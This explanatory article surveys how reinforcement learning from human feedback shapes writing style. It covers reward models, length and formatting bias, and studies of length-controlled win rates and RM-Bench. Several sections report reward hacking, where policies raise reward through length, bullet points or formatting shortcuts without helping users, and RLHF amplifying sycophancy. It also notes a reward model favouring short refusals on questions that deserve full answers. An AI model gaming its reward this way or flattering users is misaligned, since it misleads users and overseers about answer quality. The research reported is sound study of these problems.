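# Rater preference and writing style in reinforcement learning from human feedback

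## Preference scores, stylistic markers and what a correlation between them can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, score highly. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which made it widely known.

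Models trained on human preferences tend to earn better ratings, and their answers also look different. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows two answers to the same question from Tülu 3, an open family of models. The version without preference training answers in four paragraphs of plain prose, while the version with it gives similar information at greater length, using numbered lists and bold labels.

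Preference scores and formatting may rise together because raters liked the formatting and training produced more of it. But a model that has learned to explain things more fully will also write longer answers and break them into steps, so raters may instead have preferred the fuller explanations. To decide between these accounts, one has to consider carefully what the ratings measure and which answers to compare.

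### How the training works

The classic recipe comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. As Lambert describes it, the model first learns to imitate roughly 10,000 example exchanges, mostly written by people. The result is called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. It then writes several answers to the same prompt, and human raters mark which they prefer. OpenAI collected these comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

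Those comparisons serve to fit a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into one strength score per item:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two answers, *r* is the score, and *d* is the first answer's lead over the second. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves these probabilities the same. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to maximize the probability the formula assigns to the raters' choices.

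In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a further batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a restraint the policy can wander into text that the reward model overrates by accident, such as strings of rare words. The training objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point:

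$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference, usually the SFT model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term takes the ratio of the policy's probability of writing an answer to the reference's, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two behave identically. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its reward.

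Neither formula contains a term for style. Bullet points can still raise a response's reward, because the reward model learns to use any feature of the text that helps predict the raters' choices.

### Three scores that share a name

Researchers use "preference" to mean people's votes, a reward model's scores or another language model's verdicts. These three measures can disagree, and they support different conclusions about raters.

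Human votes are direct evidence of which of the available answers particular people chose under particular conditions, but they do not show why. A rater who cannot check a fact may well vote for the wrong answer. Paid raters also differ from eventual users, and Lambert points out that RLHF relies on the assumption that judgments made in a controlled setting match what users will want later.

Collecting more votes removes only some kinds of error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how independent deviations that average zero shrink as votes accumulate, while a systematic shift persists, enters the reward model and changes which answers the trained policy favours. For example, if raters in general slightly prefer tidy lists, a million votes will measure that preference more precisely but won't remove it.

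Reward-model scores predict votes, sometimes poorly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) fitted standard reward models to three datasets and checked how often each model picked the preferred answer of a pair. Accuracy was 61.5% on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD, where guessing would give 50%. Only WebGPT contained human comparisons collected for the purpose. Stack inferred preferences from upvotes on technical questions. RLCD's labels recorded no human choices, because a language model had been instructed to produce the better and worse answers.

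A rising reward shows that the policy has got better at producing answers that the reward model scores highly. Past a certain point, the answers can become less useful while the reward keeps rising, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Raw rewards also have no common zero point across prompts. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt does not change any predicted choice between them, so a higher reward on one prompt than on another may be meaningless.

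LLM judges are language models that compare answers in place of human raters. Researchers usually summarise the results as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. Singhal and colleagues measured win rates with AlpacaFarm, a system of 12 simulated annotators, on 500 test prompts per task, and warned that this measure may itself favour longer answers. A win rate also depends on the opposing model, and it is evidence about human preferences only to the extent that someone has checked the judge against people on the same kind of answers.

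Reward models' stylistic preferences can differ considerably from people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between anonymous answers, and built pairs of answers to test single features such as jargon or list structure. The reward models' choices differed from people's by more than 50% for vagueness and for jargon, but by only about 15% for structure. LLM judges also favoured such features more than people did, especially vagueness and sycophancy. So reward models may be a fair guide to how much people like lists, but they are a bad guide for jargon.

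### Counting a marker

A stylistic marker is a countable surface feature of an answer, such as its length (the best-known marker), bullet points, hedges, exclamation marks or favourite words. Markers can be counted per answer or per 1,000 words, and the choice can change the finding. If a 150-word answer contains one hedge and a 300-word answer contains two, the longer answer has twice as many hedges, but both have a rate of 6.7 per 1,000 words.

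*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrase "rather than" became about seven times as common in research papers on language processing between 2019 and 2026, rising from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words. The average paper also grew by 67%, which suggests that a whole paper in 2026 contained the phrase roughly twelve times as often as one in 2019.

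Judgments also depend on whether the unit is a single use or a whole paper. Two annotators in the same study found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed a given annotator.

The number of markers per answer is better for questions about raters because it is closer to what they saw. The rate per 1,000 words is better for testing whether the prose itself has changed, but it is erratic in short texts. A single exclamation mark in a 20-word greeting gives a rate of 50 per 1,000 words. Longer answers have room for more markers, so a count per answer needs to be reported with the answer's length.

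The counting program can also make errors. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the matches for their "X, not Y" search pattern and found that 35% of those from 2019 were genuine, compared with 75% of those from 2026. An error rate that differs between the groups being compared distorts the trend, and here the raw counts would understate the rise.

### Four levels of correlation

Correlations between stylistic markers and preference scores are usually computed over one of four sets of items, and a result from one set does not automatically hold for another.

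The most direct way to relate a stylistic marker to preference is to compare two answers to the same prompt and see whether the one with more of the marker tends to win. In the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the longer answer won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, which is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.11 to 0.26. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a non-reasoning model. Readers favoured the reasoning model's story more when its sentences were shorter relative to its rival's, with a correlation of −0.59 between relative sentence length and preference. The association vanished among the pairs from the developer DeepSeek, but the two stories in those pairs had sentences of nearly equal length, which left too little variation to detect an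 effect.

Researchers can also score many answers by one model to the same prompt. With eight answers per prompt, Singhal and colleagues found average correlations between length and reward of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the same three datasets. These are far higher than the figures for pairs, partly because they use the reward model's output instead of the dataset's labels. The reward model favoured longer answers strongly, though the labels it was fitted to favoured them only weakly.

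Correlations among answers to one prompt matter a good deal, because they drive what training does next. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded measure of behaviour *g*, which could be the presence of a bullet list. If π* is the policy that best solves the training objective, then for each prompt

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

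The change in the marker equals its covariance with an exponential function of the reward, measured over the starting model's answers. Suppose half of those answers use a bullet list, and a list adds exactly one point of reward. The share of answers with lists then rises to 73% when β is 1 and to 88% when β is 0.5. If only 1% of the original answers used a list, a β of 1 would raise the share to 2.7%, because this kind of training reweights what the model already does.

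Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others under strong optimisation, so a marker can become more common even though answers that carry it score lower on average. The theorem describes an ideal optimum, which real algorithms only approximate, and it holds for the learned reward, which may not match human votes.

Researchers can also compare the average score and average marker count of checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved at successive points in one training run. This shows whether the two averages moved together, but it gives few data points, all from the same run. However, much else stays constant between checkpoints. For example, Zamaraeva and colleagues compared versions of one Tülu 3 model saved after different stages of training, which share data and recipe.

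Comparisons across different models don't isolate style, because models from different companies also differ in size, training data and much else. Analysts can use regression to adjust only for the differences they have measured. The correlation between preference and a stylistic marker across models may even run opposite to the effect of preference training on a single model. Preference training usually makes a model wordier, but Lambert attributes the high standing of Meta's Llama 3 chat models on Chatbot Arena partly to their being more succinct than their contemporaries.

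Combining different kinds of cases can also hide a relationship. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in Google's Gemini models, correlated the length of 1,200 answers with the sycophancy scores that judges gave them. The correlation was 0.178 across all answers, but 0.548 for prompts that invoke an authority, 0.510 for unethical proposals, and −0.163 for prompts that seek personal praise. The last correlation was negative because the most sycophantic replies to those prompts were short and effusive.

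### Five checkpoints, worked through

A hypothetical training run illustrates the problem with checkpoints. The win rate is measured against the SFT model, and the bullet-point counts are averages per answer.

| Checkpoint | Win rate (%) | Bullet points | Change in win rate | Change in bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 54 | 3 | +4 | +2 |
| 3 | 58 | 3 | +4 | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | 4 | +3 | +1 |
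| 5 | 63 | 5 | +2 | +1 |

The win rates and the bullet counts correlate at about 0.95, but this is weak evidence that bullet points win votes. Both series rise throughout the run, except for one pause in the bullet count, and any two series that rise together this way will correlate highly. The checkpoint number, 1 to 5, correlates with the win rate even more strongly, at 0.99. This is the shared-trend confound, in which training time pushes up both quantities whether or not one affects the other.

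A common remedy is to correlate the changes between checkpoints. Between checkpoints 1 and 2, the answers gained two bullet points and the win rate rose by four points. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the answers gained no bullet points and the win rate again rose by four points. The last two steps added one bullet point each, and the win rate rose by three points and then two. The correlation between the changes in bullet points and the changes in win rate is exactly 0.

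These data don't show that bullet points have no effect. With four changes, an approximate 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0 runs from −0.96 to +0.96, so the data are compatible with almost any correlation. If checkpoint 3 had averaged four bullet points instead of three, the correlation between the changes would have been 0.43. The win rates are also noisy. If each were based on 500 comparisons, its standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent win rates would be about 3.2 points, which is as large as the changes between checkpoints. An effect might also appear late, or come only from the first few bullet points.

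The changes show only that the 0.95 correlation came from the common trend and that this run can't settle the matter. More checkpoints would help somewhat, but repeated runs, with bullet points discouraged in some of them, would help more.

### What could lie behind a correlation

Suppose the correlation survives all this. At least three causal stories remain, and more than one may be true at once.

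The simplest explanation for a correlation between a stylistic marker and preference scores is that the marker itself influences raters. For example, they see a neat list, take it as a sign of care and prefer the response regardless of what the list contains.

A stylistic marker can also correlate with preference scores because the quality of the answer, a confounder, affects both. A model that understands a question better gives a more correct answer and also lays it out in steps. Raters reward the correctness, so answers with lists get higher scores. Another marker, such as length, can also be a confounder, since answers with many bullet points tend to be long.

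In the third story, the marker itself helps make the answer good for the reader. Someone repairing a tap may find a numbered procedure easier to follow than the same instructions in one paragraph, and a full explanation needs more than ten words. The list or the length is then a mediator, something through which a cause affects the score. *The Granularity Gap* therefore leaves open whether its judges favoured long answers or whether long answers really contained more flattery, "since praise takes words".

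Holding a confounder fixed removes a false association, but holding a mediator fixed removes part of a real benefit. For example, an analyst who compares only answers of equal length will miss the benefit of an explanation that needed the extra words. Length is often both a confounder and a mediator, so neither the raw correlation nor the adjusted one necessarily measures the real benefit.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it when the prompt and all other listed features are held fixed. They show that votes alone cannot fully separate spurious features from relevant ones, because many different reward functions fit the same set of choices. More preference data of the same kind will not solve this problem. Finer distinctions require other information, such as an intervention on the text or trusted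 labels of correctness.

### When training rewards form

These difficulties suggest a test with two questions. The first is whether adding the marker still raises the score when the substance of the answer is held fixed. Substance here means what the answer contributes to the user's aim, such as its correctness and completeness. If the score does rise, the second question is whether the gain serves the user.

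The first part requires pairs of answers with the same content but different form. Zamaraeva and colleagues do this on a small scale by testing whether reward models score a sentence higher with a particular construction than without it. Someone has to check that the content is the same, using a measure other than the preference score. A rater's overall impression is unsuitable because, if lists sway raters, it already includes the effect under study.

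If the score rises, training rewards form by itself. This can be good for users. Lambert argues that style is part of how people take in information, and mentions Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer in training in a way that he judges helped its raters. It is a problem when the score rises without benefiting the user, or when the user is harmed. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the purpose the reward was meant to capture. Evidence of benefit or harm has to come from users, for instance whether they find the answer faster, make fewer mistakes with it or still think well of it a week later.

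Both results apply to the answers on which they were measured and may not hold for others. Lamparth and colleagues stress that a reward model can rely on a feature to a different degree in a fixed test set than in the answers a policy writes after optimisation. The benefit to users may also change with repetition. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that pairwise comparison rewards a phrase for its effect in a single response but cannot measure the harm it does across a whole text. A rater who likes an exclamation mark in one answer may find it irritating by the fortieth, and a vote on a single pair of answers would not show this.

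## Longer answers: how much of the reward gain is length

OpenAI's first large experiments with human feedback, which trained models to write summaries, showed how hard it is to tell whether raters are rewarding a surface feature or something useful that comes with it.

### Copied sentences and longer summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Paid raters picked the best of four summaries, and the main models learned from 60,000 such choices. These models ended up copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Raters still preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons. A program that just copied the first three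 sentences beat the trained models 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% of the time on news.

Copying had the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and the copying models made only supported claims in 26 and 29 of them, compared with 8 and 19 for models trained to imitate human-written summaries. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying.

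But that does not explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, and admitted that they had failed to catch this in time. If so, raters preferred copied text both because it was accurate and because it was easy to check.

In OpenAI's next attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their raters much more closely. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers expected length to affect judgments, so they kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The trained models still learned to write longer summaries than people had written.

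To estimate what the extra length was worth, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It is the Bradley-Terry model with one more term:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = q_A - q_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Here *q* is the strength of the policy that wrote each summary, ℓ is the summary's length, and γ measures how strongly votes depend on length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves a length-controlled preference rate. Controlling for length lowered the largest model's (6.7 billion parameters) win rate against human-written summaries by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of this model's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

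The length control may even have removed too much, because length was probably partly a mediator. Raters also scored the summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the trained models improved most on coverage, which takes extra words.

The reward model favored longer summaries more than the raters did. People edited summaries to improve them, and other people then compared the versions. When the edit had made a summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher about as often as people preferred it (89.2% against 88.6%). When the edit had made it shorter, people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper gives two figures). This is better evidence than a correlation, because the editors were trying to improve the summaries whether they lengthened or shortened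 them.

Stiennon and colleagues also examined why their raters preferred the first three sentences of news articles to human-written summaries. The openings scored 6.23 out of 7 and the summaries 5.54. The openings were about 50% longer, and a regression predicted that they would score 5.68 at equal length, which would make length responsible for about four-fifths of the gap. The researchers then read 20 cases in which raters had strongly favoured the opening and found that the raters had good reasons. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. These summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline.

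### Splitting the reward gain

Later researchers often noticed that answers grew longer under RLHF, but they largely dismissed this as an artefact of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues studied it directly. They started from SFT models built on Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, and trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI had also used. They did this separately for WebGPT's general questions, Stack's technical questions and RLCD's dialogues. Of the three datasets, only WebGPT has direct human comparisons.

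Their main measure is the non-length reward gain. They sorted answers from before and after training by length into 20-token buckets and compared the average reward before and after within each bucket. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets that held more answers. Any gain that remains must come from something other than answers moving into buckets for longer lengths.

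A made-up case with two buckets shows how this works:

| | Share before | Reward before | Share after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 80% | 0 | 20% | 0.05 |
| Long answers | 20% | 1 | 80% | 1.05 |

The average reward is 0.20 before training and 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.85 afterwards, a gain of 0.65. Short and long answers each improved by only 0.05, so the non-length gain is 0.05, or about 8% of the total. The other 0.60 arose because 60% of the answers moved from the short bucket, where the average reward is about 0, to the long bucket, where it is about 1.

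When the two models contribute equal numbers of answers, the split is exact:

$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\sum_b \bar p_b\,\Delta r_b}_{\text{within buckets}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \bar r_b\,\Delta p_b}_{\text{between buckets}}$$

In this formula, *p* is a bucket's share of the answers, *r* is its average reward, Δ marks the change over training, and a bar marks the average of the values before and after training. Singhal and colleagues found the following.

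| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the total | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is fragile. Answers there more than doubled in length, so few buckets contained answers from both before and after training, and only those buckets allow a comparison. The researchers repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the policy closer to its starting lengths. The non-length share on WebGPT was then 15%, though the total gain had shrunk from 0.82 to 0.20. On Stack and RLCD the shares were 57% and 19%. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack's SFT model already wrote answers close to the length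 limit, so its policy had little room to increase reward by writing more.

The split also doesn't show why long answers score higher. Suppose that in the two-bucket example every short answer leaves out half of what the user needs and every long answer is complete. The calculation would still attribute 92% of the gain to length, even though users would be much better off. The gain within buckets is ambiguous too, since a policy could produce it by adding bullet points without adding words.

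### Rewarding length alone

The team then discarded the reward model altogether and trained policies on a formula that looked only at the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly *L* tokens scores 1, and the score falls evenly on either side. The target *L* was 120 tokens for RLCD, 156 for WebGPT and 250 for Stack. With the RLCD target, answers of 60 and 180 tokens both score 0.5. As a simpler comparison, the researchers drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

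The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model, as judged by the simulated annotators, followed in brackets by the average answer length in tokens. The SFT model's own rate is 50% by definition.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
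| Length-only reward without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. Each win rate comes from only 500 comparisons, so differences of one or two points mean little. This is a poor result for the reward models, because each was trained on thousands of preference labels and by this measure added almost nothing to an instruction to write answers of a certain length.

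The judges responded to more than length, and a reward based only on length can change other features of the answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won no more often than chance, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. On RLCD, too, the length-only policy wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and won far more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive padding is very unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer and won less often.

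On Stack, by contrast, all four methods, including the one that involved no training, produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time. More than half of the reward gain on Stack had come from features other than length, but this extra reward brought no visible advantage with the judges. Length's share of the reward gain therefore cannot be taken as its share of the win rate.

### From a slight majority to a strong correlation

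In WebGPT's data the longer answer won 55.7% of the pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Part of the difference arises because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, regardless of how steeply. A reward model might learn only that longer answers win slightly more often. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of only 0.23 points. But if the model's scores rose in a straight line with length, the correlation would be exactly 1, however small the slope.

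So the 0.72 mostly shows that the reward model had learned little besides length. Its accuracy of 61.5% fits this reading, and so does the only slightly higher accuracy of a larger reward model with 13 billion parameters. A weak preference can still steer training if the policy finds few other ways to raise its reward.

One remedy is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between length and reward disappeared on WebGPT (−0.13) and Stack, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing, and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1% while the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Some of the lost accuracy was to be expected, because a model that stops using length will score worse on test pairs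 in which longer answers still win more often, and balancing leaves less data to learn from.

On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and won 57% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the balanced version also wrote somewhat shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but it won only 44% of comparisons. The Stack result shows that a reward model can reward something other than length, and that LLM judges can prefer the shorter answers that result, but this happened on only one of the three datasets.

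Another method added artificial pairs that labelled a rejected answer to a question as better than a good answer to an unrelated question. This teaches the reward model to check whether an answer fits its prompt. The correlation with length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy, but the policy trained on Stack still wrote answers of 256 tokens. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage, including length penalties, reduced the growth in length but never eliminated it, and they always lowered the reward.

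To find the source of the length bias, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs over five passes through the data. They measured the reward model's confidence on each pair as the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. Most pairs stayed close to zero, so the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. The pairs it got confidently right were mostly ones where the preferred answer was longer, and the pairs it got confidently wrong were mostly ones where the preferred answer was shorter. The researchers concluded that the model learns to use length from a small set of "easy" pairs and learns very little from the rest.

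This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Any model that relies on length will be confidently right when longer answers win and confidently wrong when they lose, regardless of how it came to rely on length. A better test is to train without the easy pairs. When the researchers trained only on low-confidence pairs, about half of the data, the correlation on Stack fell from 0.55 to 0.31. On WebGPT it fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so the easy pairs can't be the whole cause there.

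A side experiment shows that reinforcement learning does not lengthen answers by itself. The team trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, where a brief refusal is often the safest reply. The reward model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not make the answers longer.

### Judges and useful words

All the win rates above come from the simulated annotators, which ran on GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models. If these judges favour longer answers, the length-only policy could have matched ordinary PPO because that bias raised both win rates. The result would then be better evidence about the judges than about what people want. The figures for non-length reward gain don't use the judges, but they only describe the reward model.

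Longer answers can also be better answers. One of the sample questions asks what a strong magnet will separate: two kinds of glass, two kinds of cups, iron and aluminium nails, or sand and salt. Before training, the model replied only with the cups. Afterwards it correctly chose the nails and explained why at length. The explanation is partly muddled and includes, for example, the claim that the force between the two metals drives them apart. A rater would still have been right to prefer the second answer, and the pair would have counted as a win for the longer one.

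Any method that removes the effect of length risks discarding cases like this one. In a 2025 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues tested length balancing and a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts for which annotators favour the longer response.

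*One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore requires a reward model to ignore length only when correctness is held fixed, so that a wrong answer never outscores a right one just by being wordier. It tests this with school mathematics questions, whose answers can be brief or wordy without becoming wrong. The wordy correct answers averaged 477 words. This standard is sensible for questions with one correct answer, but it is harder to apply to requests for advice, where it is difficult to tell whether the extra sentences are padding.

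Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to isolate the effect of length by rewriting answers. Suppose a reward model prefers a 300-word answer A to a 150-word answer B. They generate versions of each answer that keep the meaning but change the length, for instance by cutting A to 150 words, and repeat the comparison. If the ranking reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they classify the original preference as length bias. They then add the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B marked as the better answer. They also add pairs made by worsening the content while keeping the length fixed. They report less length bias and policies that write more concisely.

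The method depends on the rewrites. Kim and colleagues use an automatic classifier to check that they preserve meaning, but a condensed explanation might pass that check and still be harder to follow. The relabelling also assumes, based on the reward model's reversal, that B should win once the lengths are equal, though no person has compared the new pair.

### Length in newer reward models

Reward models' scores still depend on length and formatting. RM-Bench, a test published in 2025, measures this with pairs of answers, one known to be correct and the other wrong. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. In "Easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in "Normal" pairs the styles match, and in "Hard" pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that scored only content would be equally accurate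 on all three.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on about 74,500 preference pairs, starting from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The reward model's accuracy was 87.6% on Easy pairs, 70.6% on Normal pairs and 42.4% on Hard pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. On Hard mathematics pairs its accuracy was 21.4%, so it usually scored an elaborate wrong answer higher than a plainer right one.

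To fix this, they changed how much each training pair counts. They first estimated how the model's errors on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs would change if a given training pair counted for slightly more. They then calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and trained a new reward model with those weights. About 5% of the pairs had negative weights, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

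Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 percentage points to 56.6%, and accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%, so the overall average barely changed. The new model's mistakes depended less on style, but it was no better in general at recognising correct answers. Because the researchers built the weights from RM-Bench, some of the improvement may be specific to that test. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark they had used only to choose settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

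A large difference in length was a poor guide to which training pairs had taught the bias. Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer tended to count for less, but the correlation between the weight and the difference in word count was only −0.23. Wang and colleagues also tried weights calculated from length alone, and these overcorrected. The model became more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and its RewardBench 2 score fell much more.

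Length can carry real information, as one side effect of the reweighting shows. RM-Bench includes questions that touch on safety but deserve an answer, so the right response is usually a full one and the wrong response is a short refusal. On the Easy version of these questions, the reweighted model's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment on those pairs. The longer answer in these pairs was preferred for a good reason, and reducing the model's reliance on length also weakened its preference for full answers over short refusals.

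### Length without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference model. The policy's own probabilities then imply a reward for any answer. In a common version the formula is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

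where |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens. The original version doesn't divide by length, so a long answer can build up a larger reward simply by having more tokens.

Outputs also got longer under DPO, which does not use a separate reward model. When Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on their datasets, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were much smaller than under PPO, except on Stack.

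The preference data can make the bias toward longer answers much worse. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap way of producing such data without raters. A large model and a small model from the same family answer every prompt, and the large model's answer counts as preferred. With two Gemma 2 models, the preferred answer was longer in 87% of pairs, typically by more than 700 characters. With two combinations of Qwen3 models, it was longer in about 82%. In a comparison dataset that drew on many models and used an LLM judge to rank the answers, it was longer in only 55%.

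They also derived how well a single feature, such as the use of bold text, can identify the preferred answer. If the large model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the small model in a share $p_r$, the best achievable accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

For example, if the large model uses bold text in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%, a program that looks only for bold text will pick the "preferred" answer 70% of the time. More prompts won't help, because the two models will still use bold text at different rates.

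Policies trained on these two-model datasets were about 27% better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones than policies trained on the many-model dataset, but they gained much less on benchmarks. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gained an average of 4.8 percentage points across four benchmarks with the many-model data and lost 0.1 points with the two-model data. Curci and colleagues describe this as reward hacking.

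Length can't be the full explanation. When both answers came from OLMo2 models, the preferred answer was longer in only 44% to 48% of pairs, and training still went badly. For one of these OLMo2 combinations, a simple classifier given only formatting, not length, could still separate preferred from rejected answers well on mathematics questions, so shortcuts other than length remained.

The researchers did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence linking these shortcuts to the poor results is indirect. They also built a dataset from nine models, again without a judge, so that no two models' writing habits would dominate. Three of the four models they trained on it improved more on average than with two-model data, but all stayed well below the results with the judged dataset. Using more models recovered some of the lost performance, and the rest may depend on having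 a judge compare the answers.

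## Confident and agreeable tone: what raters reward when they cannot check the facts

Controlling for length does not control for tone. A model can state a wrong date confidently or cautiously in almost the same number of words, and a rater who does not look the date up may judge the answer by how sure it sounds. Raters may also favour an answer that agrees with the person asking. These preferences are harder to study than a preference for length, because a computer can count words but a person has to judge whether an answer is confident or agreeable. By then, that person has usually formed an opinion of the whole answer.

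### Rating quality and errors separately

In the first experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers read 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people. One group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or getting a fact wrong.

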